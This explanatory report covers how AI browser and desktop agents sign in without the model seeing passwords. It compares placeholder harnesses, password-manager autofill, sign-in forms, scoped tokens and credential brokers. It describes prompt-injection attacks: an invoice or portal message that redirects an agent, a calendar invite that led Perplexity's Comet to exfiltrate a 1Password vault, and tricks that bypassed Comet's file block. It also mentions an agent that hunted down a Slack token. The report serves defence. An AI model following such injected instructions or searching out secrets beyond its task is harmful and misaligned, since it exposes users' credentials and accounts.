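In the 40-request version of this task, the password appeared in the model's input 110 times. When the harness fills in the password, the model never receives it, and the provider's records contain only the label, however long the provider keeps them.

A harness can still expose the password if it makes the swap too early. Anthropic's sample code repeats typed text in its result, so if a developer swaps in the password before calling the sample function, the result sends the password back to the model. The harness should also write its log entry before the swap, or the log will contain the password.

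The filter makes failed logins harder to debug. Reading the box back gives `x_pass` whether the harness typed the label without swapping it or typed the right password and the filter then hid it. The developer needs a separate record of whether the swap happened, which doesn't have to include the password.

### How five tools do it

Browser Use's *Sensitive Data*, a guide to versions before 1.0, tells developers to put labels such as `x_user` and `x_pass` in the task. In version 1.0, released on 10 November 2026, the model instead writes Python code and enters a password by calling `type_secret('password')`. The old placeholder tags now cause an error and type nothing.

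Playwright MCP, a Microsoft server that gives models browser tools, can load passwords from a file. According to Playwright's *Configuration*, the server replaces a placeholder with the real value as it types and removes matching plain text from its responses. This option avoids the flaw Snyk found in the playwright-mcp skill, which required the model to write out the password.

Placeholders in Stagehand, Browserbase's browser-automation library, are variable names between percent signs, such as `%password%`. The version 3 agent supports them only when it isn't running a computer-use model, the kind that clicks at screen coordinates. Version 4 has no autonomous agent, and the developer writes out each step instead, as Stagehand's *Prompting best practices* explains. So neither version supports placeholders for a computer-use agent, although a developer could build the same substitution into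 their own harness.

Amazon's Nova Act doesn't need a placeholder, because the developer's program, not the model, types the password. In the example in the *Nova Act SDK*, the program asks the agent to enter the username and click the password field. Ordinary Python code then asks a person for the password at the command line and types it through Playwright, and the program asks the agent to sign in. The model has less to get wrong because it doesn't choose when to use the password, but the developer has to know in advance where the login comes in the task.

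In Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a company saves a username and password for a website or desktop program. Microsoft keeps the password in its own encrypted storage or in the company's Azure Key Vault, and the agent uses it when a sign-in prompt appears for that site or program. Microsoft's documentation describes a preview of this feature, but Digital Applied (2026) reports that it is now generally available and includes the Key Vault option.

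The tools differ most in how they keep a password from going to the wrong place:

| Tool | What limits where the password goes | Weakness its maker mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Browser Use 1.0 | Address patterns, if the developer adds them | Scripts, screenshots and live views can reveal the password |
| Playwright MCP | Nothing in the secrets setting | The option is "a convenience, not a security boundary" |
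| Stagehand 4 | Nothing in the variables setting | Caching sends the values to Browserbase |
| Nova Act | Any check the developer writes | Screenshots may include what Playwright typed |
| Copilot Studio | A login domain or program name | Some kinds of desktop program may not work |

Browser Use has the most carefully documented check. It uses the address of the frame that will receive the keystrokes, because a page on the right site can contain a frame from a different one. It gets that address from the browser because the page's own scripts could report a false one. If it can't identify the frame, it doesn't type a password restricted to specific sites.

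Nova Act's example has no such check. The allow list described earlier is checked only when the agent observes the page, but the program types the password between two of the agent's turns. A developer could check the page's address just before the program types the password. Having Playwright fill a specific password box would also be safer than typing into whatever has focus, in case the agent's click missed.

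### A label on the wrong page

If a placeholder isn't restricted to specific sites, the harness will replace it with the real password on a hostile page as well as on the intended one. Browser Use still lets developers make a secret available on every site, which is the simplest way to set one up.

The LoginTrap experiments show why placeholders need site restrictions. Guo and colleagues didn't test placeholders, but an agent that accepts a fake login as part of its task would probably enter the placeholder in the form, and the harness would then replace it with the real password if the placeholder had no site restriction. Warnings in the agent's instructions and supervision of its actions reduced leaks in those experiments but didn't eliminate them. A site restriction would have kept the password from the fake page even when the agent filled in the login form.

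The restriction also has to be narrow. One example in Browser Use's older guide begins with `http*://`, which also matches unencrypted connections. Ahmed and colleagues found that models often signed in over such connections, so the harness should catch this mistake. A pattern such as `*.example.com` accepts every subdomain, which is risky if the site lets customers run pages on their own subdomains. Browser Use's cloud service can import logins from the password manager 1Password, but it ignores 1Password's setting for exact domains, so a user who had limited a password to one address would have to set the limit again.

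Even a narrow site restriction doesn't help if the agent types the label into the wrong field on an allowed site. Suppose another customer sends the agent a message through the supplier's portal, telling it to reply with `x_pass`. If the agent complies, a harness that checks only the address would type the real password into the reply, even though the model had never read it.

The harness can prevent this by filling only boxes that the page marks as password fields. That stops the reply, but not a fake password box that someone has planted on the real site. Browser Use's documented checks cover the address but not the type of box, so developers who want this protection may have to add it.

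### Scripts that read the password back

A script can read back a password that the harness has typed into the page. The text filter should catch the password if the script returns it unchanged, and Browser Use's filter also catches the common encodings. But a script could print the password with a space after every character, a form that Browser Use doesn't list.

In Browser Use 1.0, the model's Python code can read the secrets directly, without using the page, because they are in the memory of the process that runs the code. Browser Use removes environment variables whose names contain words such as `TOKEN` or `SECRET` from this process. But the code can still read the user's files and the environment of the user's other programs, including the one that runs the agent. Browser Use says that this is "not a sandbox" and advises running untrusted tasks in a container or a virtual machine.

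The setup therefore protects against accidents much better than against a model that searches for a password. A search like the one that led GPT-6 Astra to the Slack token could find the portal password here. A safer harness would keep its secrets in a separate process, under an account that the model's code can't access.

A browser can also keep the real password out of the page. In *Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret*, Gautam, Yadav and colleagues (2025) built a version of Firefox in which a password manager fills the password field with a random dummy. When the user submits the form, the browser replaces the dummy with the real password in the outgoing request, so scripts on the page can read only the dummy.

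Before making the replacement, the password manager checks that:

- the page isn't inside a frame
- the connection is secure
- the request is going to the site saved with the password
- the dummy isn't part of the web address
- the dummy is still in the field where the manager put it.

The last check would also stop the attack through the portal's reply box, because a dummy password entered in the wrong field isn't replaced with the real one. The modified browser worked with 97% of the 573 popular sites the researchers tested.

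The researchers designed this for people, whose passwords are exposed to advertising trackers and malicious code on the pages they visit. It should also work for agents if the password manager runs where the model's code can't reach it. The main obstacle is that it needs a modified browser, because extensions in ordinary browsers can't change the contents of a request. The researchers see little sign that browser makers will allow this.

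### What the text filter misses

A text filter can remove only the secrets on its list, so it won't remove a new API key or a colleague's password that appears on a page the agent opens.

Short secrets are hard to filter even when they are on the list. Browser Use replaces a value of fewer than four characters only where it stands alone, because replacing it everywhere would damage longer words and numbers that contain it. Filtering can also reveal a short secret. If a hostile page lists all 1,000 possible three-digit card security codes, the filter replaces the real one with its label, and the missing number is the code. This wouldn't work against an 18-character random password.

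Replacement can miss longer details when they appear in pieces. In *PrivacyGuard*, Yuan and Li (2026) studied systems that replace personal details with labels before an agent's instructions and screenshots leave the device. In one of their examples, an address appears whole in the task and later in fragments on the screen. A system that reused labels only for exact matches scored 0.04 out of 1 for recognising such variations as the same detail, while a method that tracks the parts of each detail scored 0.81.

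Passwords are easier to match than addresses because nobody abbreviates them. But an exact match would still miss `Tamarisk-4471-Oboe` if it were split across two lines or partly covered.

Ordinary bugs have also caused leaks. Aikido (2025), a security company, reported that Browser Use sent the results of earlier actions to the model without filtering them, so the model received any password an action returned. The bug affected versions 0.7.8 to 0.11.0. Going by the release dates in Browser Use's *browser-use 1.0.8* (2026), it lasted almost three months before the fix in December 2025.

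Playwright MCP had a similar gap until June 2026. Its filter covered most tool responses but not the browser's console, where web pages write debugging messages. A page that logged the password would show it to the model, according to Bug0's *Playwright MCP and CLI now redact secrets from console logs*. The fix has limits, which Bug0 describes fairly even though it sells a competing way to handle test passwords. For example, Playwright's recordings of network traffic can still contain passwords.

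Neither report mentions an actual theft. Both bugs arose because the developers had to filter every route back to the model and overlooked one. A bug report by fredluz, in *[Security] Sensitive values leaked into stdout and model transcripts* describes a simpler example, a browser tool for agents. The tool's typing command returns everything it typed, and its cookie command does the same with cookies. A harness using this kind of tool would have to rely on its filter to remove the password from each reply.

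Other copies never go through the filter, because they aren't on their way to the model:

- **Files.** Browser Use doesn't filter a file that the model's own code writes. If the code saves the contents of a login form, the file contains the password.
- **Live views.** Browser Use runs its browser in its own cloud by default and prints a link to a live view of it. Anyone with the link can watch what the agent types and take control of the browser.
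- **Caches.** Stagehand can store actions on Browserbase's servers so that it doesn't have to ask the model again. Stagehand's *Act* warns that the values of variables go there too, and advises developers to turn caching off for any call that includes a password. It is off by default.

In the default Browser Use setup, the browser runs on Browser Use's servers, so the password has to go there too. The placeholder hides it from the model and the model's provider, but not from Browser Use.

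### Working without screenshots

The text filters above don't cover images, so Browser Use's older guide recommends turning off the model's vision. Playwright MCP has a setting that leaves images out of its responses. After each run, Browser Use 1.0 also sends the model another request to judge the run, which includes the last few screenshots unless the developer has turned off vision.

Without screenshots, an agent that clicks at coordinates can't work. One that reads the accessibility tree can still fill in most forms, but it can't interpret a chart or a scanned invoice.

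Hiding only the sensitive parts of each image is a compromise, but it has drawbacks. *CAPED* (2026), which proposes a privacy filter for phone agents, rejects masking everything because agents need some of the hidden information and controls to do their tasks. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026) attributes part of the problem to detection software that misses some private details and covers things the agent needs. In Yuan and Li's tests on a set of private screenshots, their system exposed about 63% fewer details than an earlier one, but it still exposed some.

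For an ordinary password, turning off screenshots probably does more harm than good, because the password field already shows dots. A harness could hide most one-time codes and other visible secrets by blacking out the field it has just filled. It could also type the password and press Enter in one action, so that the next screenshot normally shows the page after the login. In Nova Act's example, by contrast, the agent has to look at the filled-in form to find the sign-in button.

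### Typing into desktop programs

Placeholders also work in desktop programs. The harness sends simulated keystrokes to the operating system, so it can enter a password even in a twenty-year-old accounting program that has no API and doesn't support password managers. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that signs in to a vendor's portal and a desktop business program every night with nobody present.

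By default, Windows asks for an administrator's password on a separate secure screen where ordinary programs can't type, so a harness running as an ordinary program can't enter the password there. A company can turn off the secure screen, but that makes it easier for malicious software to imitate the password prompt.

A desktop program has no web address for the harness to check, so the harness could confirm that the password is going to the right place by checking which program's window has focus. Copilot Studio matches each desktop password to a product or process name, such as `Notepad`. This check would stop the agent from typing the accounting password into a chat window that had popped up in front. It is weak protection against an attacker, because anyone can give a program the same name. The program's location on disk and its digital signature are harder to fake.

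A program's name also isn't enough when the program is a browser. Microsoft's examples of desktop program names include `msedge`, the process name of its Edge browser. If a company saved the portal's password under that name, the match would presumably succeed on any site open in Edge. Website passwords should be tied to a web domain, even when the agent controls the whole desktop.

The harness can also use the operating system to check whether the focused box is a password field. Windows programs can mark their password boxes for accessibility software, and a harness that types only into marked boxes won't put the password in a document or a search bar. Checking both the box and the window's identity comes fairly close to the check that a browser allows.

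The harness should run both checks immediately before it types, because another window can appear in the seconds between the model's screenshot and its action. The harness can check the focus and start typing within milliseconds.

Some programs don't mark their password boxes. Microsoft warns that stored passwords might not work in Java programs, games, command lines or Electron apps (desktop programs built from web pages). It doesn't explain why, but programs that draw their own boxes often give the operating system little information about them.

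Command lines usually show nothing while someone types a password. But if the password prompt has already closed, the password appears in plain text as an ordinary command, and the computer may save it in its command history. On Linux, the harness can check whether the terminal is hiding what the user types.

Remote desktops such as Citrix, which Microsoft also lists, are the hardest case. To the harness, the whole remote desktop is a picture inside one local program, the remote-desktop viewer. The harness can't check which remote program has focus or whether the box is a password field, so it has to rely on the model's reading of the screenshot. If the harness can run on the remote computer instead, it can make both checks there.

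## Sign-in by the user or a password manager

A placeholder needs a harness that holds the password, and usually a developer to set it up. Products for the general public more often leave the login to the user or a password manager. The model stops at the login page, the user or password manager fills in the form, and the model continues from the signed-in page. The model never writes a type action for the password, even one containing a placeholder.

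### Takeover, and the form that followed it

The oldest of these methods is takeover, in which the agent pauses and the user types into its browser while the model receives no screenshots. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, paused when a task required a login and prompted the user to take control of its virtual browser. OpenAI captured no screenshots until the user gave control back, and the agent then tried to continue where it had stopped.

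Takeover works with almost any login, because the person can do whatever the site requires, including solving a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors). But it protects only what happens during the pause. If the bookkeeper returns control before submitting the form, the agent may still be able to read the password from the page, so it is safer to finish the login first.

The user also has to recognise a fake page unaided. The login page is open on a remote computer, so the password manager on the bookkeeper's own laptop normally can't compare the page's address with the saved one. A password typed during takeover goes to whatever has keyboard focus, just like the agent's own keystrokes.

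OpenAI's next product, a cloud browser, worked only on public pages when it launched in July 2026. According to OpenAI, it did not accept credentials or use password managers. A task stopped if the site required a sign-in, so the browser could not do the invoice task.

A sign-in form followed on 25 August. As OpenAI describes it, a login now goes like this:

1. The agent reaches a supported login page and pauses.
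2. A second model checks the request, and the place where the details will go, for signs of phishing or deception.
3. ChatGPT shows the user the site's address and a preview of the form. The user can also inspect the live page.
4. The user enters the username and password in ChatGPT's own form, and a security code if the site wants one.
5. The form sends them straight to the remote browser. The model doesn't see them, and ChatGPT doesn't store them.
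6. The agent resumes on the signed-in site.

Step 2 partly makes up for the missing password manager, but it relies on a second model to judge whether the page is fake, whereas a password manager checks the page's address against the saved one. OpenAI doesn't publish how many fake pages the second model catches. In Ahmed and colleagues' tests, models often signed in at wrong addresses unless they had the correct one to compare. A model used only to spot phishing may do better, and the user also gets a second chance to notice a wrong address.

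In *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, Voorhees (2026) tried the form the day after its release and could not get it to work at all in Safari on a Mac. Some sites blocked the login. In other cases ChatGPT asked the user to take over, but the interface had frozen or the login panel never appeared. On an iPhone, the form worked on a site with a simple username and password, and Voorhees got into Apple's affiliate dashboard after a manual takeover and several rounds of CAPTCHA.

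This tested whether the feature worked, not whether the password stayed hidden. But a user who can't get the form to appear may expose the password by pasting it into the chat instead.

### Saved logins for dots

Since 2 December 2026, users of OpenAI's dots haven't had to type their password each time. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says a dot can fill in a login saved in a personal 1Password vault or in ChatGPT's Password Manager if the user approves. Xcelcor, which compared the announcement with OpenAI's release notes, adds a third source, the password manager on the user's phone.

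For 1Password logins, OpenAI states that the model isn't shown the password. It's less clear how ChatGPT's Password Manager works. Xcelcor found no help page for it, so it couldn't tell readers how to delete a saved login. OpenAI presumably keeps those passwords from the model too, but the manager has to store them somewhere, unlike the August form, which passes the password on without storing it.

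ChatGPT Wallet, available to Plus and Pro users in the US, similarly lets a dot pay without revealing the card details to the dot or the shop, and the user approves each purchase. OpenAI still requires the user to take over for the most sensitive actions, such as changing a password or transferring money.

### How 1Password fills a login for Claude

Wang (2025), in *Closing the credential risk gap for AI agents using a browser*, explains that agents kept stopping at login pages, and users pasted in their passwords to keep them moving. In response, 1Password launched Secure Agentic Autofill for Browserbase's cloud browsers in October 2025. A copy of the 1Password extension runs inside the remote browser. When the agent needs a login, the user approves the request on their own device, which sends the password to the extension through an encrypted channel, so the agent never handles it.

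MacRumors' *1Password for Claude Lets AI Log In Without Seeing Your Passwords* (2026) reports the July launch of a version for the user's own computer. It runs only on a Mac and requires both companies' desktop apps and browser extensions. 1Password has published its side of the design in some detail:

1. The two desktop apps pair once. 1Password uses the Mac's code-signing system, which identifies a program's publisher, to check that the request comes from Anthropic's genuine app. The user then confirms the pairing.
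2. At the start of each agent session, the Claude app names the session and 1Password issues keys for it. Every later request must prove that it comes from a session holding those keys, so another extension can't borrow the approval.
3. At the portal's login page, Claude asks for a login and can attach a short reason.
4. The 1Password app shows the bookkeeper the request, with the matching login already selected. The bookkeeper can approve it, choose a different login, add more or refuse.
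5. The approved login goes, encrypted, to 1Password's browser extension, which keeps it in memory and never writes it to disk.
6. Claude stops reading the page. The extension fills in the login, but only if the page matches a website saved with it, then submits the form and verifies that the submission went through.
7. If the submission failed, the extension clears everything it filled in. Claude then starts reading again and learns only whether the attempt succeeded.

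The order of the last two steps matters because an agent has a reason to inspect the form after a failed login, as an earlier section described, and by then the form is empty. Step 6 also adds the address check that plain keystrokes lack.

Claude learns which login it used. For each approved item, it receives the title, the username or email address, and the saved websites. Engadget's *1Password will let you hand your data security over* reports that 1Password's newer product for other agents hides usernames as well as passwords. That differs from 1Password's own account of the Claude version, so users should assume that the model can read the username.

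The product fills passwords and one-time codes but doesn't support passkeys, which replace a password with a key stored on the user's device. 1Password also warns that sites using "Sign in with Google" and similar buttons may not work as intended.

Like a well-built placeholder, a login through 1Password keeps the password out of the context. Its advantage is that a separate program holds the password. In Browser Use 1.0, the model's own code can read the secrets from memory. 1Password keeps them in its app and extension, but the company acknowledges that an attacker who can run code under the user's account could interfere with its protections. An agent with a command line on the same Mac may have such access, so the case for this separation is strongest when the agent is confined to the browser.

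### Other agents and other password managers

In October 2026 the company extended the idea to other assistants with 1Password for Agents. An agent identifies itself with a digital key, the user sees which agent is requesting which login and why, and the approval lasts for one session. Engadget says it works with Meta's Muse, Grok Bot, Town, Claude Duet, and ChatGPT Work and dots. The Czech article *ChatGPT se za vás nově přihlásí na weby* (Letem světem Applem, 2026) is more cautious, reporting that support for Muse and Grok Bot was due within days and giving no date for the OpenAI and Anthropic products. It adds that accounts on 1Password.eu, the company's European domain, weren't yet supported.

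Claude Duet is Anthropic's assistant for working while the user is away. Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026) describes a sign-in form much like OpenAI's. The user types the password in the Claude app, which encrypts it and sends it directly to Duet's cloud browser. Anthropic says Duet can't read the browser's cookies or sign-in tokens either. At the time, 1Password support was only planned.

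Chrome's agent, auto browse, which launched on 28 January 2026, can use Google's own password manager. 9to5Google (2026) reports that the agent can fill in saved logins once the user has authorised it. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* states that the password manager doesn't share passwords with Gemini in Chrome. Chrome's settings list the sites where "Gemini can sign in for you", and the permission for each site lasts until the user removes it from the list.

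When Gemini works in a cloud browser, it hands control of the live browser to the user at a sign-in page, according to Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works*. In the US, Google Password Manager can also fill in the login on that page if the user approves the site.

| Design | Who enters the password | What checks the site | When a person has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | The user, in the agent's browser | The user | At each login |
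| ChatGPT's sign-in form | The user, in ChatGPT | A second model and the user | At each login |
| 1Password for Claude | 1Password's extension | A comparison with the saved websites | At least once per agent session |
| Google Password Manager in Chrome | The password manager | The user's list of approved sites | Once per site |

A person also has to act again when a site's session expires, except in the last design.

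The claim that the model never receives the password comes from the companies themselves. It is plausible, since filling in a form doesn't require a model, but Browser Use and Playwright MCP made similar promises and each overlooked a way for the password to get back to the model. There don't appear to be any published independent tests of these sign-in methods. An outside firm with access to the source code has examined Duet, but Duet's cloud browser and sign-in form were still being tested in late October.

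A good test would use a marked fake password and search for it afterwards, much as Chen and colleagues did in their test of skills. An outsider can search the agent's replies but not everything the model received, so the company would have to cooperate.

### Approving a request that should be refused

Each of these designs relies on a person to notice when something is wrong, and people get worse at this with practice. Anthropic calls approval fatigue "a serious issue", because a user who gets too many requests starts tapping through them. The company expects to keep adjusting how often Duet shows these requests.

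A bookkeeper who collects invoices from 40 suppliers each month would face 40 prompts, nearly all of them routine, if each login needed separate approval. 1Password lets the user add several logins to one approval, so a single prompt could cover all 40. The agent could then use any of them until its session ends. Each login still works only on its own site, which limits the risk, but a hijacked agent could sign in to all 40 accounts without asking again.

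A mistaken approval can do less harm when a password manager fills in the login than when the user types it. Suppose an email leads the agent to `ebuy.shop`, the fake Amazon page in *From Monoliths to Swarms*, and the user approves the Amazon login without looking. 1Password should still refuse to fill in the password, because the page's address doesn't match the saved one. If the user types the password into a sign-in form instead, nothing compares the addresses, and the attacker gets the password unless the second model has detected the fake page.

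1Password's own troubleshooting advice can lead users to bypass its website check. If 1Password doesn't suggest the right login, the company tells users to edit the website saved with the item so that it matches the sign-in page. This is sensible when a supplier has moved its portal, but on a fake page it would remove the protection, and a user in a hurry may not check which has happened.

Address checks also don't help when the site is real but the agent's task doesn't require signing in there. An instruction hidden in an invoice might make the agent request the bookkeeper's bank login, with the reason "to confirm that the payment arrived". The address check would pass because the bank's address is correct. 1Password treats the agent's reason as an unverified claim and displays it as plain text, which stops an attacker from imitating 1Password's own buttons or warnings. But the agent can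 still give a false reason, and only the bookkeeper knows that the task was to download invoices.

Attackers can also bypass the agent and send the user a fake password request. Anthropic warns that any password request sent by email or text message in Duet's name is fraudulent, because real ones appear only in the Claude app or on claude.ai, during a sign-in that the user started. The last condition is useful, but it would be harder to apply to an assistant that starts tasks by itself, as OpenAI's dots do. Dots can already text some Pro users, so a fake text asking those users to sign in somewhere could look quite normal.

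A breach at 1Password in November 2026 may make it easier to target customers with fake 1Password approval requests. MacRumors reports that the breach exposed some customers' names and email addresses, but no vault contents.

### Passwords that miss the protected route

None of these designs protects a password that the user pastes into the chat, which OpenAI tells users never to do.

Thieves can steal such a password from a careless provider, as an experiment by the security company Dragos shows. According to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*, Dragos sent nearly two million prompts containing fake secrets to AI services between July and November 2026. Thieves took a couple of hundred of the fake Amazon cloud keys, tried some within hours and used them for tens of thousands of requests. The results cover a range of providers and resellers, and Cybernews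 doesn't name OpenAI or Anthropic among those compromised.

Once 1Password has submitted a login form, the website has the password, and any script on the login page could have read it. 1Password lists this among the risks it accepts, since it applies equally when a person signs in. The website could also display the password again after the login, and the model could then see it. MacRumors reports that 1Password checks after filling that no secrets are exposed on the page. This check presumably covers the page that follows the login, but not an account page that the agent opens later.

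Well-run sites never display a password after login, because they store it in a form that can't be turned back into text. Old supplier portals and the settings pages of office equipment may display it. The bookkeeper could sign in to such a site by hand and check whether the password appears before letting an agent use the site.

### Logins when nobody is there

An agent that works overnight can't get approval while the user is asleep, and 1Password's rules for Claude don't allow standing approvals. The extension discards a login when the agent reports that the task is complete, when the browser closes, or after nine hours, whichever comes first. If the bookkeeper approves the portal login at 6 p.m., the extension discards it by 3 a.m., and a job that reaches the login page at 5 a.m. has to wait for a new approval.

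Duet's background routines follow the same approval rules as its other work, and ChatGPT's cloud browser pauses whenever it needs a sign-in. In practice, these agents work unattended only on sites where they are already signed in. Whether a monthly invoice job can run unattended therefore depends on how long the portal keeps a session open. If the portal ends sessions after a day, the bookkeeper has to be available to sign in every month.

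Google's per-site permission works better for unattended sign-ins, as do the stored credentials in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, which let an agent sign in every night by itself. But no one sees the request, so an agent that can sign in for a legitimate task can also do so after reading an injected instruction. The address check is then the only protection left at the login, and it doesn't help if the attacker wants the agent on the real site.

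A standing permission seems reasonable for a supplier's portal that contains only invoices, but for a bank the occasional delay is probably worth it.

### An agent inside an unlocked vault

A password manager is much less help if the agent can operate it. Most people leave the browser extension unlocked while they work so that it can fill in logins, and an agent working in the same browser can use it too.

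Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes an attack that the researcher Stav Cohen demonstrated on Perplexity's Comet. It begins with a calendar invitation containing instructions for the agent. Comet reads the invitation while doing an ordinary task for the user, then opens 1Password's website, where users can view their vault. An unlocked 1Password extension can sign the browser in automatically. Comet then reveals the stored passwords and sends them to the attacker through ordinary web requests.

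Zenity extended the attack to a full account takeover, which gave the attacker the entire vault and locked the owner out. The user never clicked on anything suspicious, and the original task appeared to finish normally.

1Password published *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension* (Hall and Sen, 2026) on 30 January 2026, about a month before Zenity published its account. The advisory stresses that the attack doesn't break 1Password's encryption or bypass its controls, and that the agent can do only what the signed-in user could do. It also says the extension fills logins only on matching sites, handles one item at a time and has no command to export everything.

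Those limits apply to the extension, but the worst part of the attack happens on the website. Hall and Sen acknowledge that an agent there could view and edit items, open account pages and change settings, which is consistent with Zenity's claim that it took over the whole account.

The two companies disagree somewhat about what went wrong. Zenity reports that 1Password traced the root cause to how Perplexity's Comet browser carries out an agent's actions, and that Perplexity fixed the problem before the research came out. Zenity's co-founder, Michael Bargury, calls it "an inherent vulnerability in agentic systems" rather than a bug. Zenity's experience with a related attack supports his view. Perplexity had blocked Comet from opening files on the user's computer, and the researchers got past the block twice, once by putting `view-source:` before the address and once by adding a `#` to the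 end.

1Password responded by adding a setting that stops the unlocked extension from signing in to 1Password.com automatically. Hall and Sen also recommend locking the extension when browsing untrusted content and turning on confirmation prompts for sensitive items such as credit cards and contact information. The advisory leaves users to decide whether to turn on prompts for logins too. The Decoder noted that some of the fixes were optional, which left the default configuration exposed.

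Agentic Mode, which launched with 1Password for Claude in July, turns on automatically whenever Claude takes control of the browser, even if the user has never connected the two products. The extension then removes its suggestions, save prompts and notifications from the page, so the agent can't click them. The agent can get a login only by requesting one, and the request appears in the desktop app, outside the page.

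This closes the route through the extension's buttons, but two gaps may remain. The extension has to detect that an agent is in control, and 1Password's instructions describe this only for Claude, so a browser like Comet might not trigger Agentic Mode. 1Password also doesn't specify whether Agentic Mode blocks automatic sign-in to its website. If the user has already opened the vault there, an agent with access to the same browser session may not need the extension. So it still makes sense to turn off automatic sign-in and close the vault's website before starting an agent.

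Agentic Mode also prevents the bookkeeper from using the extension to sign in to other sites while Claude is in control, unless they first close Claude's group of tabs. An agent with its own browser avoids both problems. For example, ChatGPT's cloud browser has no access to the user's extensions or existing logins, so an agent following an injected instruction there has no unlocked vault to open.

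## What a signed-in agent can still do, and credentials with narrower powers

Hiding the password from an agent protects the login, but the agent no longer needs it after signing in. The supplier's portal treats every click as the bookkeeper's own, even if the agent is following an instruction that a stranger hid in an invoice.

Password theft and session misuse are separate harms. Someone who copies `Tamarisk-4471-Oboe` can sign in next month from another computer, and can try it on other sites in case the bookkeeper reused it. A misdirected agent can act only through its own browser and only until the session ends, but it can immediately do anything the account allows.

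### What remains once the password is hidden

Suppose the agent follows an attacker's instruction while downloading invoices. In the last column, the agent signs in with a separate account that can only view invoices.

| What the attacker wants | Password in the context | Password hidden | Hidden, with a view-only account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign in later from another computer | Possible, unless the portal also wants a code | Prevented | Prevented |
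| Try the password on other sites | Possible | Prevented | Prevented |
| Get copies of the invoices | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Change the bank account for refunds | Possible | Possible, unless the portal asks for the password again | Prevented |
| Create an API key | Possible | Possible, unless the portal asks for the password again | Prevented |
| Reset the bookkeeper's password by email | Possible if the agent can read that inbox | Possible if the agent can read that inbox | Possible if the agent can read that inbox |

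Creating an API key and resetting the password are the most serious of these, because they turn misuse of a session back into theft of a credential. The portal displays a new key on a page the model can read, and the key usually keeps working after the session ends. To reset the password, the agent requests a code from the portal, finds it in the inbox and chooses a new password, which is then in the model's context.

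Many sites ask for the current password again before a sensitive change. This stops an agent that can't supply the password, but not one that has it in its context. A harness that replaces a placeholder with the password anywhere on the right site would let the agent pass the check, and a password manager might too if its approval is still valid. Developers could prevent this in the harness by letting it use each placeholder only once per task.

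ChatGPT's cloud browser asks for confirmation before actions that are hard to reverse or that create a financial or account commitment. OpenAI treats this as separate from permission to open a site, so approving the site doesn't approve a payment there. These confirmations should work best when the consequence is obvious. A model might treat creating an API key as a routine step, for example, because it moves no money.

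### Sessions that outlast the task

ChatGPT's cloud browser stays signed in after a task ends. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* notes that the session cookie stays on a remote computer the user can't see.

If the invoice job takes 20 minutes a month and the portal keeps sessions open for 30 days, the agent needs the session for about 0.05% of the time it is open. If the agent uses the same browser for other jobs in between, an injected instruction on a restaurant's website could send it to the portal, where it is still signed in. By default, ChatGPT asks before it opens a new site, but it may not ask before returning to one the bookkeeper has already approved.

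The bookkeeper can sign the agent out by clearing the portal's cookies in ChatGPT's settings, but this deletes only the browser's copy. If someone has copied the session cookie, their copy may work until the portal ends the session. Signing out on the portal normally does that, and many sites also have a button that signs out every device. Changing the password ends other sessions on only some sites, so it's safest to sign out on the portal first and then clear the cookies.

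Other agents that save logins have the same problem. Eigent, for example, reuses cookies from sites where the user has signed in, and its documentation recommends using a dedicated browser profile and removing sessions that are no longer needed.

Shorter sessions reduce the exposure, but how much work they add depends on how the agent signs in. A harness that types a stored password can start with an empty browser every month and discard it afterwards, which takes a few extra steps. If a person has to approve or type each login, a long session saves them effort, so these sign-in methods encourage people to leave the agent signed in.

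### A separate account for the agent

The simplest way to limit a signed-in agent is to give it an account with few permissions. If the portal lets customers add users, the bookkeeper can create one that can only view invoices. Then, even if an instruction deceives the model into trying to change the refund account, the portal blocks the request.

A separate account also makes the agent's actions easy to find in the portal's records, and the bookkeeper can disable the account without affecting anyone else's login. A leaked password is less serious too, because the thief can get invoices but can't change the company's settings.

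The agent's access to email also needs to be limited. The bookkeeper could forward the supplier's messages to a separate mailbox and let the agent read only that one. The agent could then collect the codes for its own account without seeing reset links for other accounts. On a shared computer, a separate operating-system account can keep the agent away from the bookkeeper's files and browser profile.

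This approach depends on what the software offers. Some portals allow only one login per customer, charge for each extra user, or give every user full control. An agent with a view-only account can still leak everything it can view.

### Tokens with named permissions

A delegated token can limit what an agent does without requiring a separate user account. OAuth is the usual system for issuing one, and it is behind most "allow this app to see your calendar" pages. The agent's software sends the bookkeeper to the portal's own sign-in page. The portal lists the requested permissions, such as viewing invoices, and if the bookkeeper approves, it issues a token that allows only those actions. The software never receives the password, and the bookkeeper can cancel the token without changing the password.

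Anyone who holds an ordinary OAuth token can use it, so a token that leaks from the agent's context can be misused like a password, though it grants fewer powers. An extension called DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) ties the token to a private key. The software has to use that key to sign a new proof for each request, so a thief who has only the token can't use it.

Permissions can also be more specific than "view" or "edit". Descope, an identity company, sells a product that lets a business allow a shopping agent to place orders but not to touch account settings or payment methods. Help Net Security's *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps* (2026) reports that the product can also send an approval request to the customer's phone, so an agent that finds a flight overnight can hold the fare until the customer approves it in the morning. The announcement gives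 no test results.

Delegated tokens are still uncommon among tools built for agents. In 2025, Astrix Security examined 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to outside tools. It found that 88% needed credentials and 53% relied on fixed API keys or similar long-lived tokens, while only 8.5% used OAuth.

### Brokers that make the request themselves

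A credential broker holds the secret, hides it from the agent and uses it on the agent's behalf. It can also limit the agent's power by refusing requests that its rules don't allow. In *CapSeal*, Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) built a broker for web requests to an API and commands on a remote computer over SSH (a standard way to operate another machine by text).

If the supplier had an API, the invoice job would go roughly like this:

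1. The agent's software connects to the broker, which identifies it through the operating system and doesn't rely on what the software claims to be.
2. The agent asks for a capability, which is permission for one narrow kind of action. Here it might be a GET request (one that reads data) to the portal's invoice address, using a key that the agent knows only by name.
3. The broker checks its rules, then grants the capability, refuses it or asks for further approval.
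4. The agent sends its request with a handle that works only in that session, plus a counter, a one-time random number and a timestamp, so that nobody can record the request and send it again.
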